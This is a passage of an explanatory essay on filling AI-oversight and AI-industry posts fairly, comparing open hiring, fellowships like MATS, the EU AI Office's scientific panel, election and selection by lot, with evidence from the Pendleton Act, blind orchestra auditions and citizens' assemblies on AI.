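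| Anonymous review | Hides names, and sometimes colleges, from assessors | Bias by sex, ethnicity or background |
| Limits on referrals | Gives recommended applicants no separate queue | Knowing nobody at the company |
| Paid training fellowships | Pays newcomers to learn under supervision | Years of badly paid preparation, and the lack of a well-connected adviser |
| Public calls for expert panels | Invites anyone qualified to apply for a seat | Appointment by private invitation |

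### The examinations of 1883

The United States government tried several of these measures at once in the 1880s. Under the spoils system, officials had given federal jobs to people with political or personal connections. After a disappointed office seeker fatally shot President James Garfield in 1881, his successor signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883. It required open, anonymously graded examinations for certain jobs. The government held them all over the country, and newspapers printed the dates. Would-be clerks took tests in spelling, copying, penmanship and arithmetic, which someone with an ordinary school education could pass. For each vacancy, the hiring officer had to choose from four names ranked by score.

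Moreira and Pérez (2022), in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?*, studied about 25,000 men newly hired in Washington between 1871 and 1893. Because the Pendleton Act exempted the lowest and highest posts from its examinations, they could compare how recruits changed in jobs with and without an examination. They looked for the recruits in earlier censuses but found full information about parents for only 12 per cent.

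People hired by examination came from families that ranked six percentiles higher by wealth nationally. The share with professional fathers rose by five percentage points, or nearly half, while the share of manual workers' sons fell. The share of immigrants fell by four points and the share of immigrants' children by seven. The share of Black employees was already low and did not change, and the richest families kept their large share.

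The reform helped people with good schooling but few connections, whom Moreira and Pérez call educated outsiders. The new recruits were less likely to have a father in government or to have grown up in Washington. Poorer applicants lost out. Under the old system, urban party machines gave jobs to immigrants and workers in return for political support, so connections were spread more evenly than schooling. The reform made schooling count for more, which hurt poor applicants most in states with very unequal schools. Tutors were advertising examination coaching within the year.

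Moreira and Pérez do not defend patronage, and they discuss studies with different results. David Autor and David Scarborough found that testing applicants did not reduce a retail firm's hiring of minorities. Kuipers and Sahn found that civil service reforms in small and medium-sized American cities increased the representation of immigrants. Whether a test helps poor applicants seems to depend on what selectors relied on before.

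AI developers have nothing like the party machine. People make many of the useful connections in this industry at the same few universities and companies that train them, so a poor applicant without the education is unlikely to have the connections. Replacing contacts with tests should therefore harm poor applicants less than it did in 1883. But it would probably still benefit educated outsiders most, such as a physicist in Warsaw who knows nobody in San Francisco. The translator's daughter may become one of these outsiders, but her mother, whose expertise is in how the systems affect translators, would gain very little.

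### Degrees and screens

Employers can also stop asking for degrees. Fortune (2024) reported, from job adverts on Indeed, that software development was among the occupations that dropped such requirements fastest after 2019. At large firms, however, this has changed who gets hired only slightly. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) examined 11,300 roles at such firms. Where firms had dropped the requirement, the share of workers without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points, according to Higher Ed Dive. But firms had dropped it for only 3.6 per cent of roles, so the change opened a job to fewer than one in 700 of the people hired in 2023. Academica's summary of the study, *Skill-based hiring lags behind policy changes*, adds that 45 per cent of the firms changed their policy but not their hiring. Another 18 per cent hired more people without degrees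 for a while and then reverted.

A manager who no longer requires a degree can still prefer applicants who have one, and she probably will unless she has another way to tell who can do the job.

Anonymous review goes further, because it hides the fact that might sway the person choosing. The best-known evidence comes from orchestras that began holding auditions behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds. Many musicians auditioned more than once, so they could compare the same person's results with and without a screen. This matters because the women in blind auditions may have been better or worse players, on average, than those in the others. In a 1997 version of the study, Goldin and Rouse reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of passing certain preliminary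 rounds by 50 per cent, and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. They also attributed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in women among new hires to the switch to blind auditions.

These estimates are less certain than their fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse warned that some had large standard errors and that one persistent effect ran in the opposite direction. The statistician Andrew Gelman later wrote that he could not work out how they had calculated the 50 per cent figure (The Jakarta Post, 2019). Goldin replied that it came from isolating certain cases involving the same people. Reason's *Junk science* called the findings significantly overstated. But noisy data do not rule out an effect, and *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing the screen. Screens probably reduced bias, but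 the size of the reduction is not well known.

An audition also tests most of what a violinist will do in the job, much more than an hour of anonymous coding tests of a researcher's work. Selectors choosing a trustee or director have good reason to want to know who the candidate is, including how she behaved when an earlier employer put her under pressure.

### Paid ways in

Frontier developers and safety organisations now run fellowships that pay newcomers to do research under supervision. One of the largest is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, which matches about 120 fellows at a time with experienced researchers. In summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel, and some fellows could work remotely. This support covers much of what an unpaid summer in Berkeley would cost a fellow.

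MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for one summer's programme and only 126, or 5.7 per cent, received offers. AI systems graded the early stages, and researchers then considered the remaining 804 applicants.

By MATS's own count, 80 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. People who win a place against such odds might have done well anyway. MATS put 63 applicants on its waiting list in 2026. Comparing their careers with those of the fellows, as Chetty and colleagues did with college applicants, would give a better idea of what the fellowship adds.

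MATS helps participants build a network. Alumni who answered a 2025 survey most often credited the program with improving their research skills (32 people) and résumés (30), but 24 named professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Someone with no contacts in the field can therefore make them through an open application, which is better than having to meet the right people at Stanford.

Yet contacts may already help people to get in. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that researchers listed 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation as acceptable candidates, compared with 7.2 per cent of other applicants. Applicants with such referees had often done relevant work, so the gap does not measure favouritism. But it shows how hard limiting referrals would be, because a referee who has watched someone work provides evidence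 as well as a connection.

Work samples were meant to provide evidence about applicants that doesn't depend on whom they know. MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but was almost unrelated to how mentors later rated the fellows. The test may still be useful, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted, and a test that weeds out weak applicants can correlate poorly with ratings among the strong ones who remain. Still, all the information in the applications together explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. AI has also made it harder to tell whether applicants did the work themselves. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a research test with a separate grade, "Cheated", for applicants who misused AI tools.

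The summer 2026 selection was also partly anonymous. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 7.0 per cent of women and 8.3 per cent of men met the mentors' standard, compared with 10.2 and 9.3 per cent in the cohort before. The gap between women and men in each cohort could easily be due to chance. Anonymity may have changed little because there was little bias by sex to remove at this stage. Women made up less than a third of those who gave their sex in either year.

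A selection method can only help people who apply. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, people who had not been to college made up at most 2 per cent of applicants in each of five cohorts. MATS advertised through a popular YouTube and TikTok presenter in 2023, but no large influx followed, at least at first.

Anthropic runs a similar programme. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a project with a mentor from the company, and they don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. More than 35 per cent of past fellows later worked full-time at Anthropic. But an advert for an earlier cohort required fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic offered no help with visas. The translator's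 daughter, who has only a Portuguese passport, would have had to get a visa by herself even if she met every academic standard.

### Mistakes and secrets

Employers have a serious reason to rely on people they know. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. A bad hire therefore wastes supervision time that the organisation cannot replace. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the opinion of a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

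A hypothetical example shows why even a fair-minded manager might act this way. Suppose colleagues recommend 40 people, half of whom would do the job well. An open advert brings 2,000 applicants, and one in 20 of them would do the job well. A test passes 80 per cent of the good applicants and 10 per cent of the others.

| | Recommended | Open advert |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 2,000 |
| Would do the job well | 20 | 100 |
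| Good applicants who pass the test | 16 | 80 |
| Other applicants who pass the test | 2 | 190 |
| Good applicants as a share of those who pass | 89% | 30% |

The advert finds five times as many good applicants, but only 30 per cent of those who pass the test are good. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise that share to 77 per cent among those who passed both. If the second test were a four-week trial, though, giving it to all 270 people would take more than 20 years of supervised work in total.

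The harm done by bad hires is therefore a reason to improve trials rather than to abandon open hiring. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials designed only to assess candidates, which could screen four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship. They also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of every fellow, so that employers who had never met the fellow could trust the assessment. A bad trustee could do far more harm than a bad junior researcher, but Anthropic's trust has only five seats, and interviewing 100 candidates for one of them would cost the company very little.

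The need for secrecy makes open hiring riskier, because a dishonest employee could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and pass them to a rival or a foreign government. Employers can still accept applications from everyone and vet only those they intend to hire. They can also give newcomers access in stages. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public access to commercial ones, according to the University of Chicago, so they can produce publishable research before anyone has to trust them with secrets.

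Under staged access, a fellow working on public models may do excellent research without learning to build safety measures into a commercial model, the job in which people decide how the translator's system behaves. People interviewed by MATS said this job can be learned only at a frontier developer. The developers mostly fill those posts with engineers they already employ.

### A public call in Brussels

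In June 2025 the EU opened recruitment for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set out the rules:

- Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact.
- They could not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems, and had to declare interests going back five years.
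- At least four-fifths of the 60 members had to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.
- Each of those countries would have between one and three members, if it had suitable candidates.
- Suitable applicants who missed out would go on a reserve list.

The European Commission (2025) rules also gave preference to the underrepresented sex when two candidates were equally qualified. The independence rule stands out because it excludes people who currently work at a frontier developer, which is usually an advantage in this field.

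The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the call. The Commission's list of members includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the area that the quota favours, including citizens of China, Egypt and Ukraine. A developer choosing from its own circle would have been very unlikely to choose that mix. To protect secrets, the Commission had members sign confidentiality declarations and follow its rules on classified information, rather than excluding foreigners.

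In other ways the panel is less surprising. Most members are academics. The Commission pays members only for tasks it appoints them to lead or contribute to, so they generally need another income. Five of the 60 are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge, and three more appear in an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The panel also includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most famous AI researchers, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. All of them may have been among the strongest applicants. The Commission's page doesn't give the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell how much competition they faced.

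Panel members have influence but little control. They held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, but they can only advise and warn, and the Commission decides what to do. The Commission also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its enforcement unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin.

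Britain's AI Security Institute recruited faster and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, which showed that a government could attract able researchers on public-sector pay. But the number of staff is not enough to tell whether open competition found people private networks would have missed, and senior recruits such as Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung were already industry insiders.

### From the junior post to the boardroom

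The Pendleton Act exempted bureau chiefs and officials who needed Senate approval from examinations, and open hiring in AI has the same gap. A developer can recruit every fellow and engineer by fair competition while its founders keep their voting power and its directors choose one another. Opening the lower posts may even encourage employers to rely more on the exempt ones. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) found that customs offices covered by the act hired more people into posts without an examination, and that the reform did not make collecting revenue more cost-effective. An AI company could similarly advertise jobs on its safety team but leave the real decisions to a small, privately appointed committee.

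Defenders of open hiring can reply that junior staff rise to more influential positions. Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow before he founded Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, and he now sits on the EU's panel. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". But few applicants follow this path. If 5.7 per cent of applicants get a place and 10 per cent of those later co-found a safety start-up, about six in 1,000 applicants will do so. A start-up that tests models also does not control them. People also rise slowly, and a fellow who needs 15 years to reach an executive post will arrive long after today's leaders have made decisions that may be hard to reverse.

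Another reply is that junior staff already have power if they act together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to quit. Open hiring could change what employees use that power for, since a workforce from many countries and backgrounds might defend different things. But employees have leverage only while the company needs them. Organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. OpenAI's employees also used their power to restore a founder, and users had no part in the decision.

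Open hiring can spread, as it did in the US civil service. The examinations at first covered about 10 per cent of federal posts, and according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *The Civil Service Act*, later laws extended the merit system to more than 90 per cent. Posts for trustees and outside directors can be advertised too. In Britain, ministers normally fill the boards of public bodies through advertised competitions. A panel assesses the candidates, and an independent commissioner oversees the process. Anthropic's trustees could fill their next vacancy in a similar way by publishing the criteria, inviting applications and letting outsiders draw up the shortlist.

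The British system also shows how an open competition can go wrong. Richard Sharp became chair of the BBC in 2021 after a competition that anyone could enter, but before applying he had told Boris Johnson, the prime minister who chose him, that he wanted the job. He resigned in 2023, when an inquiry found that he had failed to tell the selection panel about his part in a matter concerning a loan guarantee for Johnson.

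## Is choosing people by lot more equal than competition or election?

Sortition means filling a public role by random selection, usually from volunteers and with quotas so that the group resembles the population. An old practical argument for it is that a minister who fills a post by lot cannot steer it to a friend. Defenders of sortition also argue, on moral grounds, that drawing lots shares out office more equally than any contest can, even a fair one.

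The most often cited precedent for choosing people by lot is Athens. Each year the city drew lots for the 500 seats on its Council, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly. Nobody could serve more than twice, and the Council's chairman was chosen by lot every day. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) gives an estimate that about a third of all citizens sat on the Council at some time. Athens also drew 6,000 jurors a year and assigned them to courtrooms by lot for a single day, so a defendant had little time to work out whom to bribe. But Athens had only some 30,000 citizens, all men. It also elected its generals and finance officers because those jobs called for expertise, as Zakaras notes in *Lot and Democratic Representation*.

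### Free voters and fair contests

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020) that elections conflict with equality even when everybody follows the rules. His argument has these steps:

1. An election is democratic only if voters are free to choose candidates for whatever reasons they like.
2. Free voters may favour candidates who are rich, famous or good-looking, or who belong to the sex or race the voters prefer, and nobody can hold the voters to account for it.
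3. None of these features makes anyone a better legislator.
4. A procedure that lets selectors favour people for irrelevant reasons violates the candidates' equality of opportunity.
5. Free elections therefore violate the candidates' equality of opportunity.
6. A lot gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so it does not.

Abizadeh does not object to voters preferring a candidate for her political skill or public spirit, and he would keep elections. He thinks elections let a people act together and hold its representatives to account, while selection by lot secures equality and impartiality. He therefore wants a parliament with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot. In Canada, the Senate would become the chamber chosen by lot.

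Formal equality of opportunity complicates step 6, because it requires selectors to judge applicants on relevant qualifications, and a lot ignores qualifications. If a hospital drew its surgeons by lot from all adults, trained surgeons could fairly complain that nobody had considered their training. A lot is compatible with the formal standard only where any adult could do the job well enough, which is roughly how the Athenians used it.

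### Lever's replies

In *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2023), Annabelle Lever doubts that a lottery is the best way to choose political representatives, even if it led to wiser decisions. In a direct reply to Abizadeh, she agrees that real elections are unjust and that all citizens are equally entitled to hold political office, but not that elections are unequal by nature.

She points out that voters' freedom to be unfair does not by itself reduce anybody's chances. If voters enjoy a candidate's good looks but would have elected her for her policies anyway, her rivals have lost nothing. So step 5 depends on how voters actually behave, which Abizadeh's argument does not establish. This answer is incomplete, though, because an employer who reserved the right to reject women would give female applicants a grievance even before he rejected any of them.

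Lever cites evidence that most people still vote for a party and its ideas. The political scientist Kathleen Dolan found in 2014 that gender stereotypes did little to explain how Americans voted. But these findings concern people who are already on a ballot, and a candidate without money or connections may drop out long before that. They would also be a poor guide to a public vote for a position such as a seat on an AI company's safety committee. No parties contest such seats, so voters who had never heard of most candidates would have little besides fame to judge them by.

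Where parties do exist, Lever suggests that they can protect candidates from prejudice. In some party-list elections, people vote for a party, which decides the order of its candidates and can move women or members of minorities up the list. This could work well, since rules can constrain how a party's selection committee chooses but not how voters choose in a secret ballot. However, it takes the choice between individuals away from voters, which supports part of Abizadeh's argument.

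Lever also questions Abizadeh's line between relevant and irrelevant features. Charisma helps a politician persuade people to volunteer for difficult tasks. Voters who have only ever had prosperous white men to choose from may have good reason to want a different kind of candidate. Abizadeh would set quotas for gender, age and visible minorities in his assembly, so it is hard to see why voters should not be allowed to consider the same features. Lever's reply succeeds for those features but is weaker for wealth and fame, which few people would defend as qualifications.

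Her most damaging question is what voters owe to candidates. A hiring manager acts for an organisation and has a duty to give applicants a fair hearing, but a voter is using her own say in who governs her, and she may not owe a losing candidate any justification for how she used it. If she owes him none, he has no claim to be judged on merit, and step 4 fails for elections even though it holds for jobs.

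Lever then turns the argument against lots. People can usually refuse to serve, and some groups refuse more often than others, so Abizadeh and most other defenders of sortition want quotas. Suppose a town of 10,000 graduates and 10,000 other adults is choosing a panel of 100, and 1,000 of the graduates but only 500 of the others are willing to serve. If organisers draw from all 1,500 volunteers, each has a 6.7 per cent chance, and about 67 of the members will be graduates. If they reserve half the seats for each group, the panel resembles the town, but a willing graduate's chance falls to 5 per cent and a willing non-graduate's rises to 10. Lever concludes that defenders must give up either equal chances for individuals or a representative panel. She is right, but the unequal chances under quotas seem tolerable. A twofold difference in volunteers' chances is minor compared with the difference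 between the chances of a founder's friend and a stranger, and organisers can publish the quotas and defend them.

Another drawback of a panel that mirrors society is that the largest group in society will also be the largest group on the panel. Lever gives the example of birdwatchers, who could get their way without consulting anyone else if they were that group. Elected parliaments can give minorities vetoes or guaranteed committee seats, but she thinks such privileges would be hard to justify on a panel whose members are chosen by lot and speak only for themselves. Requiring a two-thirds majority would avoid part of this problem because it gives no member special status, but it would also make change harder.

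Lever's replies refute the claim that free elections necessarily wrong candidates, but not the simpler claim that choosing by lot spreads the chance of holding office more evenly. Most people will never be candidates, however, and how each method affects those who do not hold office matters more to them.

### Legislatures of strangers

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elections with lotteries. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), a review of Guerrero's 2024 book of the same name, says the book proposes 20 legislatures, each with 450 members chosen by lot and each responsible for one subject, such as health care or trade. *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* (Jakobi, 2019) describes an earlier version, in which members serve for three years and learn from experts. They may refuse the job, but it might pay between $500,000 and $1 million a year. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a short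 statement of his case, describes the members as "like better-informed versions of ourselves". Powerful interests could not decide who became a candidate, and no member would have a campaign to pay for.

Guerrero also thinks a lottery gives people a better opportunity than a vote does. Greene reports that Guerrero puts a person's lifetime odds of serving at roughly 12 per cent, whereas their odds of changing the result of an election are extremely small. The 12 per cent must depend on many other bodies besides the 20 legislatures. With three-year terms, the legislatures would need 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 over 60 years of adult life. With about 260 million American adults, each would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of serving in one.

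Jakobi makes a similar comparison for Germany, where each member of parliament represents about 86,700 eligible voters. She argues that an equal chance of having real influence is at least as egalitarian as an equal share of almost no influence. But people waiting to be chosen by lot can't act together to remove a government the way voters can.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on what a varied group can work out. In the review essay *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Pénigaud de Mourgues reports Landemore's view that differences in how members think can make a random assembly comparable to an assembly of experts. In *The Theoretical Debate about the Sortition Turn*, Kubikova explains that Landemore's "open democracy" combines representatives chosen by lot with others who put themselves forward. The second route helps people like the translator in Lisbon, who knows how an AI system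 has changed her trade but would probably never be chosen by lot.

Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, whose book *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) is the subject of Pénigaud de Mourgues's essay, think these proposals mistake equal probability for equal standing. On their account, a lottery equalises only the chance to "exercise unilateral power over others". In an election, millions of people choose between programmes and so limit what the winners can do until the next election. This also counts against Abizadeh's view of elections as contests of looks and charm, since voters who reject a candidate are often rejecting a programme.

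Lafont and Urbinati also doubt that members of a random assembly would decide as everyone else would, because people of the same age, sex and class want different things. Lever makes the related point that people often trust politicians who do not resemble them, partly because they chose those politicians. Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks Lafont and Urbinati are unfair to their opponents. Nobody would say "You must obey me, because I am like you", he writes, and an assembly with no other claim to rule would have to win the public over with reasons. That seems plausible for a parliament that depends on millions of people to obey its laws. But a panel with the legal power to halt the release of an AI model could do so without persuading anyone.

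Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, holds that rule by lot necessarily creates objectionable social and political inequalities that democracy avoids. *Umbers* (2019), a summary on a blog that favours sortition, also gives his practical doubts: lobbyists would find inexperienced members easy to sway, and members with no hope of re-election would have less reason to find out what the public wants, or even to do the job competently. Yet Umbers accepts some uses of lots. In passages from his dissertation that a reader quotes below the summary, he proposes a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence and deliberate, to review policies that affect cognitively disabled people and put its reforms to all voters in a referendum. He calls the plan "perfectly consistent with the requirements of political equality". Lafont and Urbinati likewise accept a random panel that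 selects and amends proposals, if citizens at large can start the process and vote on the result.

Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery" would give the vote only to a small random sample of citizens, who would first go through a process to build their competence. In *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition*, Filimon Peonidis argues that this scheme and all-powerful legislatures chosen by lot both conflict with the idea of a people who govern themselves as equally valuable, fully participating members. Under López-Guerra's scheme, everyone has the same chance of becoming a voter, and the voters might choose more wisely, but many people who lost their vote would feel that they had lost something important. A supporter of Guerrero's legislatures who shares that feeling has to explain why an equal chance of a seat can replace a vote when an equal chance of a vote cannot.

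### Equal opportunity and positive opportunity

Kolodny's theory suggests that these schemes leave out a positive opportunity to influence decisions, which he distinguishes from a merely equal one. If a town tosses a coin to decide whether to build a bridge or a school, its people's opportunity to influence the choice is equal but not positive, because none of them has any. Still, no one ranks above anyone else, since no person made the decision.

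Now suppose the town draws a name and lets that person choose. Everyone had the same positive chance of office before the draw. Afterwards, one person has power over the rest, who are equal only in having no influence over how she uses it. Kolodny's Equal Influence concerns that influence, so a lottery may provide equality without giving the rest any influence.

Shoemaker (2024) argues in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* that elections have a worse problem, which is that a single person who stands in for a whole constituency becomes the superior of each of its members. In 2017, for example, the US congressman Tom Reed faced constituents angry that he wanted to repeal a health-care law. When one of them cited a poll in which only 17 per cent of his constituents agreed with him, Reed replied that he was acting for the good of them all. In an assembly chosen by lot,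 only the assembly as a whole represents the public, while each member speaks for herself and serves only briefly.

Shoemaker's worry applies at least as well to the private boards that oversee AI companies. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, so the directors of its foundation, who never had to win an election, can give any critic Reed's answer. Replacing them with a rotating panel would stop the same few people from speaking for humanity year after year, but rotation would not give people outside the panel any power over it during its term.

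### Drawing a ballot and drawing a person

Lottery voting may seem to show that chance and positive influence can go together. Everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Saunders points out that voters have the same chance of casting the decisive ballot, but someone who agrees with many others is more likely to get her way. He recommends the method for some group decisions, especially where majority rule would shut out a permanent minority, but adds that choosing representatives raises other concerns, such as the make-up of the whole body.

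Much depends on what the lot selects. For example, suppose the same 40 per cent of people are in the minority on each of ten decisions, and no one changes sides.

| Method | Decisions the minority wins, on average | Chance that it wins none |
|---|---|---|
| One random ballot for each decision | 4 | 0.6 per cent |
| One random person who makes all ten decisions | 4 | 60 per cent |
| A random panel of 101 that makes all ten by majority | 0.2 | About 98 per cent |
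| A majority vote of the whole population | 0 | 100 per cent |

The minority does equally well on average under random ballots and a random office-holder, but with an office-holder all ten decisions depend on one draw. A large panel decides almost as a majority vote would, which is Lever's worry about the birdwatchers. The table doesn't account for real panels hearing evidence and changing their minds.

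A second difference is that in lottery voting, nobody can lobby or bribe the voter whose ballot wins, because nobody knows which ballot that will be until everyone has voted. An office-holder's name is usually public, so people know whom to lobby or bribe. Because of these two differences, showing that lottery voting is fair does not show that choosing officials by lot is fair.

### Losing to chance

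Someone who loses a draw learns nothing about herself, because no selectors have judged another person better, as they do in a contest. Pénigaud de Mourgues recalls Montesquieu's remark that "the lot is a way of selecting that offends no one". This is an advantage over co-option, which can look like a judgement on outsiders. A draw also limits what Wolff calls overspill, because being chosen at random gives nobody a reason to defer to the winner on other subjects.

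Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand do not give losers a good enough reason to accept a result unless it could also easily have gone the other way. A draw held in public this morning should pass that test. Suppose instead that a country picked its ruling family by lot 300 years ago and has kept to the result ever since. Every family had an equal chance, but that gives somebody born into one of the other families today little reason to accept the result. If Spiekermann is right, how often the draw takes place matters as well as how fair it is.

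The choice of pool can offend people too. If a company drew names only from American citizens, or only from paying customers, everyone else would learn before the draw that they did not count. Choosing by lot also implies that an ordinary person's judgement is good enough for the work, though it implies nothing about the people who lose the draw. The public might take that as a compliment if the work were deciding how much risk to accept for a useful medicine, but they would be alarmed if it were judging whether a model's advice could help someone make a virus.

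### One panel, filled three ways

Suppose a frontier developer whose systems affect 4 billion adults sets up a panel of 100 people who can stop it from releasing a model. Members serve one-year terms. Those chosen by competition or by lot serve only once, so 4,000 people serve over 40 years. Elected members may stand again, so voters can reward or punish them. Suppose also that 40,000 people have the qualifications a selection committee would look for.

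| | Competition | Election | Lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever serving | 1 in 10 for the 40,000; none for others | Best for people who are famous or well funded; close to none for others | 1 in a million for everyone |
| What the others learn | Selectors thought somebody else better qualified | Voters preferred somebody else, or that person's programme | Nothing about themselves |
| Competence | High, if selectors test the right skills | Depends on what voters can recognise | An ordinary adult's, plus whatever the panel learns |
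| Who can remove a member | The body that appointed her | Voters, at the next election | Nobody, unless the rules allow dismissal for misconduct |

The public elects neither Anthropic's trustees nor the directors of OpenAI's foundation, so the election column describes something that hardly exists. Philosophers who write about choosing people by lot mostly ask whether it would be worth giving up a vote for, but the translator has no vote at OpenAI to give up.

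Several objections to choosing by lot no longer apply when it replaces co-option. Peonidis's complaint that a lot takes self-government away from citizens does not apply where they had none, and Umbers's point about the discipline of re-election does not favor co-opted trustees, because they do not face re-election by the public either. Vandamme (2024), in *Democracy without elections and the value of political parties*, similarly observes that many objections to sortition no longer apply when it supplements elections instead of replacing them. On Kolodny's distinction, co-option gives founders and sitting directors a positive opportunity to influence who decides, and gives users none. A lot would take that opportunity away from the insiders. The result would be more equal, and the panel would owe nothing to the founders, but users such as the translator would have no more influence over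 it than they now have over the trustees.

Members of a panel chosen by lot need time to become competent, but the longer they serve, the more pressure others can put on them. Athenian jurors were hard to bribe partly because they sat for only a day, and Owen and Smith warn that without quick rotation and a narrow remit, members chosen by lot will be exposed to people with money and power. But nobody can learn to interpret a safety test in a day. If a panel sat for weeks, executives with billions of dollars at stake would have plenty of time to court its members, who might also get most of their information about the model from the company's own staff. A company could reduce this problem by having technical assessors chosen through open competition and asking the panel only how much risk is acceptable, but someone independent of the company would still have to choose the assessors.

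Choosing by lot does worst at letting the public remove people from office. If the panel approved a model in March that turned out to be dangerous, its members would leave at the end of the year as planned, whatever the public thought of them. Guerrero's scheme would remove people who were often absent or abusive, but it deliberately protects those whose views are unpopular. Greene objects that a mass movement for reform would have no outlet under Guerrero's system. Users of AI have few outlets now, but they know whom to blame and can put pressure on the same chief executive for years. A campaign against this year's panel might only get going after its members had left.

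Umbers's referendum suggests a remedy. The panel could propose a rule about what the system refuses to do, and the company's users could accept or reject it in a binding vote. Each user would have some influence, tiny but equal to every other user's, even if she was never drawn for the panel.

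## How would seats in AI oversight be filled by lot, and what have trials shown?

A government or company that wanted to fill an AI panel by lot would first have to find people willing to serve. Some groups refuse more often than others, so organisers combine the lottery with quotas. Each person's chance of being selected depends on how they combine the two.

### From letter to volunteer

Selection usually has two stages. Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel from those who volunteer.

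The AI centre of EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, recruited an assembly on AI this way in 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Letters to these addresses invited people to answer a survey about AI and say whether they could attend four days of meetings. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 volunteered and 40 took part. The average chance of joining the assembly was 0.6 per cent for someone who received a letter and 23 per cent for someone who volunteered.

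Not every organiser has a complete list of residents. For a 2026 assembly on AI in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, organisers posted 15,000 letters using voter and tax records. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers must choose which ones to contact. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for dividing the letters among them. One of its rules is that, among the towns contacted, a larger one should never receive fewer letters than a smaller one. People in towns left out cannot serve that time, but choosing the towns at random can give them a fair chance beforehand.

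The Swiss organisers measured how the group changed from one stage to the next:

| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves at 8–10 on a left–right scale of 0–10 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lived in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The first column leaves out nine in ten of the people who got a letter. Volunteers were better educated than the people who only answered the survey, and fewer of them were on the right. Vaud probably supplied so many because the meetings were in Lausanne, which is in that canton. The organisers weighted the draw to bring the assembly closer to the population, which overcorrected the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of people on the right.

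Weights and quotas can correct only for differences that organisers measure. Most of the 40 members had jobs, most lived in households with enough money, and they voted regularly. People who were short of money or uninterested in politics may have refused more often, and quotas for age, sex and education would not correct for that.

When people turn down an invitation, real access narrows before any names are drawn. If the translator in Lisbon received such a letter, she would be formally free to accept, as she is free to answer a job advert, but she freelances and might lose a client by spending four days in meetings. Snohomish County's organisers provided childcare and paid each member $500, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). For about 40 hours of work, that is $12.50 an hour, less than the state's minimum wage.

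### Quotas and unequal chances

Lever's objection that quotas give volunteers unequal chances is stronger when very few people from one group volunteer. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a panel of 40, so a simple draw would give each a 4 per cent chance. People without degrees make up half the population but only 100 of the volunteers. If the organisers reserve 20 seats for them, each of those 100 has a 20 per cent chance, and each of the other 900 has a chance of about 2.2 per cent.

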